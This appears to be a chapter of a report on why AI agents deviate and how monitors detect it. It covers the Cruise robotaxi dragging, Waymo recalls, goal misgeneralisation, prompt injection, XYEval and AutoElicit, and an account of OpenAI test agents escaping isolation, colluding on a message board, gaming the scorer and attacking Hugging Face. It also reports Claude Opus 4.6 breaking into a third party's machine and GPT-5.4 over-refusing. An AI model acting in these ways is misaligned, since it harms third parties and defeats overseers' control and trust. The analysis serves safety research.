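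An agent's means of abandoning a task also has to work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. This case supports the sceptic more strongly than any experiment does, because the agent chose the right action and the software prevented it.

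A deployer who makes it easy for an agent to stop should expect to lose some work that the agent could have done, because some agents stop too readily. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs after reading a harmless warning that the simulated service had switched off authentication. On a different harness, it read the same warning and continued.

Narrower permissions have an advantage over instructions because they hold whatever the agent plans and however long it has been running. A key that worked only in PocketOS's staging environment could not have deleted the live database, and Abdelwahab confirms that Railway offered keys limited to one environment. But PocketOS used its key to manage web domains. If it needed to do that on the live system, a key limited to that system could still have deleted the volume unless Railway also restricted which operations the key allowed. Crane asked for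 that kind of restriction. Within days Railway made a different change, announced on 1 May (Railway, 2026). Deletions through its programming interface now take effect only after 48 hours, so an agent can still order one by mistake, but it can be undone until then.

There is less experimental evidence for narrower permissions than for instructions. Li and colleagues compared harnesses that differed in many ways and did not vary permissions separately. The case for narrower permissions rests mainly on accidents like PocketOS, where one can see which restriction would have blocked the request that caused the damage.

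That is harder to see in advance. After the order for 400 cases, the retailer might well add a rule to the ordering system capping orders at 500. The same order would still pass, because the agent typed 400 and the supplier's form counted in cases.

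## Unforeseen conditions as a cause of deviation

The retailer's new cap depends on the same unwritten assumption as the original order. Companies that build self-driving cars do write down the conditions they assume, because regulators and engineering standards call for this. Their record since 2023 shows that even a careful list can leave out many conditions.

### The operational design domain

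An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated driving system to work. The engineering body SAE International includes geography, time of day, weather and road features among these conditions. A company might limit its cars to mapped city streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour, and rule out snow and thick fog. Software can keep the cars within the mapped area by refusing trips outside it, but the car has to detect fog itself.

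Designers also decide what the car should do when it cannot continue driving. Usually, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", often by pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, this condition is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash and may not be the safest option.

No list of the conditions an agent might meet is complete, partly because conditions combine. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, roadworks and a dead traffic light, have about a million combinations (2^20). Engineers who have tested all twenty separately have tested almost none of these combinations.

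A domain also describes settings, while most trouble comes from events within them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, each with a one in ten million chance of happening in any given mile. Each is rare enough to dismiss, but a car will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. After 5 million miles, a fleet has met each kind 0.5 times on average, so it has never met about 61% of them (e^−0.5) and still meets a new kind about every 1,650 miles. After 50 million miles, it meets a new kind about every 150,000 miles, a distance that a thousand cars driving 150 miles a day cover in one day. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fleet can keep meeting new kinds of event even as experience makes them rarer for each car.

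### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which was empty. The report that Cruise (2024) released includes an analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering firm hired for Cruise's investigation. The times below come from that analysis and from Koopman's reconstruction of it.

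| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
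| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode that makes the car stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent identified the false side-impact reading as the root cause of the dragging. The reading made the software choose a stop at the edge of the road instead of an emergency stop on the spot. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat its position as an acceptable place to stop, and the car drove on.

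According to Koopman, Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. The car performed a manoeuvre its designers had intended as a safety measure, in a situation where that manoeuvre was dangerous. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency, meaning the system works as built but its design is not good enough for the situation. The street, the hour and the 25 mph speed limit were ordinary for a robotaxi in San Francisco, so a tighter operating domain would probably have helped only if it had kept the cars off such streets altogether.

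It is less clear whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman stresses that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but that was the moment she landed in the lane, so the car would have needed to react instantly. The car had a better chance of avoiding the impact earlier. Its software had predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian would cross, but did not account for a possible collision between them. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

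Designers could have prepared for the car to hit someone and lose track of where they were, which is a much more ordinary event than a pedestrian being thrown from one car into the path of another. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the investigators' report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". That is fair for the exact collision, but designers did not need to foresee it. It would have been enough to have the car stay put after hitting anything that might be a person until a human had looked. Exponent found that an alert driver would not have driven on without investigating. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before driving on, and it was already moving when remote staff connected.

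### When a fleet meets the same surprise

Asking a human first can cause delays when many agents ask at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a Saturday power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

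The designers had foreseen a dark traffic light, but apparently not this many requests for help. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute, waits stay short at 90 a minute, but at 110 the queue grows by 10 every minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this backlog. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a company may struggle to untangle them if its system treats each car as independent.

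Waymo's cars have also had trouble with foreseeable conditions. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June 2026, after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had already issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Every driver's handbook covers school buses with their stop arms out, so foreseeing a condition is evidently much easier than getting a car to handle it.

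### Distribution shift and goal misgeneralisation

Test results describe how a system performs in conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. It can raise the error rate a lot even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose a purchasing agent gets 90% of its orders wrong when a supplier's page lists quantities in cases, and none wrong when the page lists them in units. If 0.1% of the pages in the test use cases, the agent's error rate is 0.09%. If suppliers then change their pages so that 20% use cases, the error rate rises to 18%.

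In that example, a rare kind of page became common. A shift can also change the right response to a situation that looks much the same. When the retailer's supplier switched to cases, the correct entry went from 400 to 34, but the form still accepted 400.

In new conditions, a system may become clumsy, or it may stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the far right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal.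 Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

The language model that produced the question "What's 6?" when there was nothing left to ask made the same kind of error. Evidence about recent agents is more important but less clear. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams. In 2026 it discovered rare cases in training where agents without team tools had found ways to communicate anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to generalisation from the team training. This explanation is plausible, and severe cases became more frequent over one training run, but OpenAI does not report an experiment equivalent to moving the coin. Anthropic's test of a deliberately mistrained version of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to such an experiment, because ordinary Claude models never attacked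 Hugging Face in the same simulation.

The Cruise car tried to get out of traffic because it had misclassified the collision as a minor side impact. Its designers wanted it to do this after a minor side impact, so the case is not a good example of goal misgeneralisation. More varied training can correct a wrong goal, but a system that misjudges its surroundings needs better sensing, or a default action that does little harm if the judgement is wrong.

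### What changes around a software agent

When a tool changes or stops working, an agent may treat the failure as an obstacle to get around. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. An agent that learns this behaviour in training may continue it even where its tools work.

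Agents also act on descriptions of their surroundings, and a good plan can fail if the description is false. Cruise's mislabelled map is one example. In another, models in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests were told they were in a simulation when they could reach real companies.

An attacker can plant an instruction, such as "forward this conversation to the address below", in a web page or email that an agent may later read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Because the harness puts the user's instructions and the page's contents into the same block of text, the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Telling an agent to distrust everything it reads doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent can also mistake genuine text for an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, dismissed a genuine legal notice as a planted instruction and amended the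 contracts anyway.

An agent's environment can also include other agents, which, unlike a map or a web page, react to what it does. An agent can build on another's workaround or mistake another's message for an order. Testing one agent at a time cannot reveal much about these interactions.

### Misleading advice

Bad advice from an honest user is harder to screen out than an attack, because the user is entitled to direct the agent. Programmers call it an XY problem when someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. For example, a shop manager might ask for a bigger storeroom when the real problem is that the purchasing agent keeps ordering by the case.

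*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this. It adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, usually in the form "I think the issue is in...". For most of the benchmarks, a language model wrote the suggestions after seeing the correct solution. The original task, environment and grading stay the same, so an agent can still succeed by ignoring the advice. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on three of the benchmarks without and with the bad advice.

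| Model | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 |

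Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, losing 46.7% of its original score on command-line work. The only exception to the pattern across all six benchmarks and five models was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which improved slightly on a harder set of software tasks.

Wu and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as generally the most resistant model, but this is less certain than it looks. On the command-line tasks, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may well be more easily misled by its own wrong suggestions. On the bug-fixing tasks, where Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all the suggestions, the Gemini models lost 9–11% of their scores, Claude 16% and GPT 21%. But Claude also did best in customer service, where the same hand-written rules generated the advice for every model, so its advantage is probably not just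 due to who wrote the advice.

The simulated customers were easy to persuade, because the researchers had told them to accept the agent's guidance if it pushed back. Scores fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before agreeing to a better solution. Adding a general warning about XY problems to the agent's instructions helped only partly. The agents also tended to restate the user's suggestion as their own idea, which could mislead anyone who later reads the trace to find where a mistake began.

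Wu and colleagues blame training that rewards compliance. This has the same structure as CoinRun, because doing what the user suggests earns the same reward as solving the user's problem whenever the user is right.

### Harmless instructions that lead to harm

An instruction can cause harm even if nothing in it is false or hostile. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system called AutoElicit to look for examples. They began with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model examined each task, the computer's starting state and a record of an agent at work, then proposed a plausible harm and a small rewording that would make it more likely. An agent carried out the reworded task, and an automatic judge checked for harm. The language model used the result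 to revise the wording and try again, under rules that kept the instruction realistic and benign.

In one task, the agent had to set up a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. When the instructions were slightly reworded, the agent turned on password login for the whole machine, although the user wanted to change only one account. This made every account easier to attack.

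The researchers started from 361 rewordings. AutoElicit caused harmful behaviour in Claude 4.5 Haiku with up to 72.5% of the rewordings that involved the operating system and up to 60.8% of those that involved several applications. It also found harms from Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's Operator. Human reviewers confirmed 117 successful rewordings, and Jones and colleagues report that these also caused harm with a range of other agents.

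AutoElicit kept revising the wording until something went wrong or it ran out of attempts, so a rate of 72.5% means that a wording that leads to harm usually exists close to an ordinary one. These rates don't measure how often agents do harm in normal use, where users will hit on such wordings only occasionally. But if one request in 100,000 led to harm and agents handled ten million requests a day, there would be 100 cases a day. The tested models are also old by now, and newer ones may be better or worse.

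Jones and colleagues study a narrower category than deviation. They count only unsafe actions that the agent's written reasoning shows it took on purpose, which excludes slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save and would also exclude the order for 400 cases. But their explanation still applies here. A user cannot state every constraint, so the agent has to infer the rest, and a small change in wording can change what it infers.

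### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being directed to. OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. For the investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined records on OpenAI's premises.

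The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. It is hard to establish in advance whether a flaw can be exploited, and METR reports an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the required way. OpenAI reports that there were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of its models had solved before the incident. This figure measures something different, because a task that no model has solved may still be possible. A model could also have "solved" an impossible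 task by another route, since OpenAI's grading checked only for the right string and not how the agent got it.

These conditions had already caused problems in training. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May with links to files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to reach them and tried to get outside access. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note in a shared service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The rebuild erased the messages, but the models had already trained in an environment with such messages.

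Testing resumed on 7 July. Late the next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started a new message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got past the limits on their internet access, then past Hugging Face's defences, and obtained some private data. OpenAI traced the activity only after the attack had ended.

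Never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved at least once.

Impossible tasks were not enough to cause the attack, however. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the test, about 4,400 of them would have had a never-solved task, yet only 1,200 used the board. OpenAI explains the difference by the agents' own behaviour, and identifies four patterns:

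- **Reward hacking.** Agents tried to cheat on their tasks, and training had reinforced some of their methods.
- **Persistence.** Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and those using the most reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident.
- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents that should have worked separately pooled their discoveries, so that each could start from what the others had achieved.
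- **Goals adopted from other agents.** One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

METR and Redwood Research agree with much of this, but put more weight on collective projects. In their account, the agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Some agents did things that helped only the others, and a few accepted a serious risk of failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for going on.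 But OpenAI also quotes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to find. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. It had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

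Those numbers are uncertain because METR did not check the classifications in detail, the sample covers a single hour, and a record of someone else's attempt could serve either purpose. But METR's reading fits the events better, at least for the days of the attack. Within hours of the first message, the agents could work out the correct string for any task without doing the task, so most of them had little need for solutions. OpenAI itself reports that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's emphasis on solutions may make more sense for the earlier episodes, when agents were searching for missing files.

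The agents kept going because they were wrong about how their answers would be checked. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a check on how an agent obtained its answer, and assumed that OpenAI's version had the same check. It didn't, so they could have submitted the string on the first night and received full marks. With an accurate description of the scorer, the agents would probably have cheated sooner instead of carrying out the attack.

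OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders should help prevent a repeat among agents that have no way to succeed, but they may do less for agents that already have the right answer and are trying to get it past a check that does not exist.

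## Detecting a deviation

OpenAI's grader checked only the answers, so it could not detect whether an answer had been stolen. Every monitor has a similar limitation. A monitor is a program or model that checks an agent's trace (the record of its inputs, actions, tool results and, where kept, written reasoning) for signs of deviation, and it can find only the deviations that show up in the comparison it makes.

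Testers of ordinary software often choose an input, write down the expected output and compare it with the actual one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this works badly for agents. The same request can have many acceptable results, and which are acceptable may depend on who is asking. Many failures show up only in the trace, and an agent can fail silently where a traditional program would have stopped with an error. Monitors therefore compare the trace with a substitute for a correct answer, such as written rules, the record of earlier runs, or a model's judgement of what the designers would accept.

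The order for 400 cases broke no rule. Every tool call succeeded, and the total of $48,000 was 400 times the price of a case, so a program that checked the rules or the arithmetic would have passed it. A comparison with earlier orders would probably have caught it, because the retailer normally spent $4,000. A model checking the trace might have detected that the product was sold by the case, if the harness had kept that part of the page.

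The retailer could also have written a better rule, such as holding any order that costs more than twice the usual amount until a person approves it. The retailer could write that rule without thinking of pack sizes, because it is based on the order's cost rather than its quantity. But the rule would also have held up the purchase made before the port strike, and the retailer was delighted with that purchase.

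### Checking each action against written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that a harness can enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the harness checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user.

The harness pauses after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. AgentSpec finds the rules with a matching trigger and runs their checks, which are short functions that return true or false. If all of a rule's checks return true, AgentSpec applies that rule's enforcement. It can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

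The main test used 750 risky coding instructions of 25 kinds, and the agent tried to run 422 programs. For two of the kinds, the agent had not written the risky code. Excluding those leaves 364 programs, of which the rules flagged 333 (91%). The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 harmless ones run, so about one alarm in six was false, even though every instruction in the test was risky.

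In household simulations, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task that the agent would otherwise have completed, and the completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. It also kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results mostly show that rules work against dangers someone has already described. They also gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the risky cases and had it write rules, which better tests whether rules work against unforeseen dangers. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For driving, o1 had no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

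Some of the model's rules fitted the examples too closely. A rule against deleting critical configuration files covered the files named in the examples but missed similar ones. Other rules were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would have stopped the household agent from watering a plant.

### Estimating the chance of a bad end

Some dangers build up through individually harmless steps. An agent that leaves the kitchen with the stove on has done no damage yet, but the risk grows the longer it stays away. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the current situation how likely the run is to stay safe.

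To use ProbGuard, experts first choose the yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs, converts the counts into probabilities, and calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state from each state. During a run, it intervenes if the chance for the current state is below a threshold.

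Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on has, at each step, a 70% chance of turning it off and finishing, a 20% chance of staying, and a 10% chance of walking out. Once outside, it has a 60% chance of coming back in time. If *a* is the chance of a safe end from inside the kitchen and *b* the chance from outside, then

a = 0.7 + 0.2a + 0.1b and b = 0.6a

which gives a ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ 0.57. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor is silent in the kitchen and warns as soon as the agent leaves. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives no warning before the danger arrives.

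ProbGuard's published results depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In driving simulations, it warned up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but at that threshold it also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the average warning time was 15.84 seconds in the best of seven scenarios and less than one second in three of them.

The household tests, which used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, had a similar trade-off. Without a monitor, the agent did something unsafe in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. When ProbGuard described the risk to the agent and let it continue, the agent did something unsafe in 14% of runs and completed 48% of its tasks, a balance most deployers would probably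 prefer.

ProbGuard treats all runs in the same state alike. If nobody had listed "this page sells by the case" as a relevant fact, the order for 400 cases would have been in the same state as an ordinary order. The estimates also came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario, but a formal guarantee of their accuracy would have needed at least 185.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needs no list of unsafe states because it learns from runs marked only as successes or failures at the end. The program turns each step into a record of the action, the tool and the result. A small neural network carries a summary of the run from step to step and updates the estimated chance of failure.

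PrefixGuard's alarm threshold was set so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. At that setting, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs across four benchmarks. In one run that failed at step 20, the alarm came at step 13. Some simpler monitors caught as many failures, but usually raised the alarm just before the run ended.

A monitor trained this way inherits the mistakes of whatever graded the runs. Huang and colleagues checked five rules about tool use in a customer service benchmark and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Training on those labels teaches the monitor to classify such runs as successful. The order for 400 cases would have the same effect if the retailer's records marked it as a success because the item was in stock.

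### Learning what normal runs look like

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on good runs alone. It learns to predict measurements of the agent's next step, such as the wording of its output, the tool it uses and whether an error occurs. The monitor treats the prediction error as surprise and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

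If the allowance is 0.5 and every step in a run has a surprise of 0.8, the running total grows by 0.3 per step and reaches 3 after ten steps. A threshold of 2 would flag this run, even though no single step comes close to 2.

The study covers 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks and four models, many with a fault that Dubey inserted at a known step. In a direct comparison on one set of tasks, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 good runs (17%). Simple fixed checks did much better. One used the tool results the agent had received to recalculate its stated total, and caught 60% of failures. Adding a second, which confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required, raised this to 96%, with no false alarms. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the same two checks, unchanged, caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

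Fixed checks have an advantage here because the tasks had totals to recalculate and a known list of required calls, which many tasks lack. The statistical monitor applies more widely, but it has to learn what is normal for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of good runs. Neither approach would have detected the purchasing agent's mistake by looking only at the form of the entry, because 400 was a well-formed number. Dubey points out that a wrong but well-formed number is undetectable without some outside reference.

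### Having a model read the trace

A language model can read the agent's instructions and trace and assess whether anything has gone wrong. It is the only one of these monitors that can, in principle, check the agent's actions against a wish that nobody wrote down. If the monitor runs live, the harness waits for its verdict before the next action, while an offline monitor reads the trace later.

General-purpose models have not detected failures very well in published tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures in Dubey's test and raised false alarms 5% of the time. It recognised all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted content on the same set of tasks, so the two work better together than either does alone. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro,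 given no training examples, was no better at picking out risky moments than a simple statistical method.

These results probably understate what a model can do as a monitor. Neither model is among the strongest available, and neither had any training for the job. The monitors also differ in what they cost and when they warn:

| Monitor | What it needs in advance | Cost per step | When it warns |
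|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Written rules | Milliseconds | Just before the action |
| ProbGuard | Unsafe states and recorded runs | Under 50 ms for household agents, about 100 ms for cars | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead in driving tests, with no false alarms |
| PrefixGuard | Runs marked as successes or failures | A small calculation, with no language-model call | Seven steps before the end in one example |
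| Dubey's statistical monitor | Good runs from the same deployment | Under 1 ms | One step after the fault in the plotted examples |
| A language model | Instructions on what to look for | At least one model call | Before the action if live, afterwards if offline |

### Why most alarms can be false

In ordinary use, deviations are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100,000 actions are deviations, and that a monitor catches 90% of deviations and raises a false alarm on 1% of other actions. It will catch 9 deviations but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alarms staff receive will be real.

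In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are deviations, *r* the share of deviations that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Catching every deviation would add only one real alarm in this example. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 ordinary actions.

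It takes a very large test to show that a monitor is that good. Dubey's later test had no false alarms in 64 good runs, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be up to about 4.6% of runs. Another of Dubey's checks, which looks at whether a tool's result has an expected form, raised no false alarms in 1,825 good runs, so its true rate could still be up to about 0.16%.

Reviewing the alarms a second time can remove most of the false ones. If a second reviewer keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, so 45% are real. At five minutes each, someone can read them in an hour and a half, compared with 84 hours for the original 1,009. However, the second reviewer discards some real alarms and cannot recover deviations the first stage missed, so the two stages together catch 81% of deviations instead of 90%.

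This calculation assumes that the second reviewer is good at rejecting the false alarms the first one raised. Two models reading the same trace may well flag the same harmless actions. If the second stage keeps 20% of the false alarms, about 200 remain and only 4% of alarms are real. A second stage that checks different evidence, such as the supplier's confirmation instead of the agent's trace, should reject more false alarms.

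False alarms also accumulate within a run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless action, and these errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor that ended the run at every alarm would make the agent almost useless for long tasks.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the alerts that OpenAI describes were real, so neither rare deviations nor floods of false alarms explain why OpenAI took so long to trace it.

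| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
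| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to an unauthorised administrator-level account | OpenAI took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

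A warning is useful only if the problem is detected, interpreted correctly and acted on, and OpenAI had trouble with each step at different times. On 27 June, the tool detected the activity and the responders interpreted it fairly well. They knew which test was responsible and that the agents were using an internal service to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The failure was the decision to let the test continue.

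On 5 July, OpenAI acted quickly but interpreted the incident too narrowly, repairing the service as if after an ordinary break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board or its significance. Agents started a new one the day after testing resumed. During the attack, from 11 to 13 July, the problem was mainly a failure to detect what was happening. OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

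Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That describes the week of the attack better than 27 June, when an alert reached people who identified the right test. Axios is more accurate in reporting that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

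OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitor, which reads what agents write while working and the actions they take. It previously used such monitors mostly on internal coding agents and much less on research runs. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident and gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of incident.

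An earlier alert would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's new procedure may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to pause the test, because they had already confirmed that the alert was real.

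Such a rule is disruptive if false alarms are common, since every one that takes more than half an hour to dismiss stops somebody's work. Staff who have seen many false alarms may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer.

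### Anthropic's search for past incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The incidents Anthropic found involved seven runs, and a random 5% sample would have missed all seven about 70% of the time.

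Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the scan had left out. Those runs had also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. A better monitor would also have missed this incident in the original scan, because its transcript was not among the 141,000.

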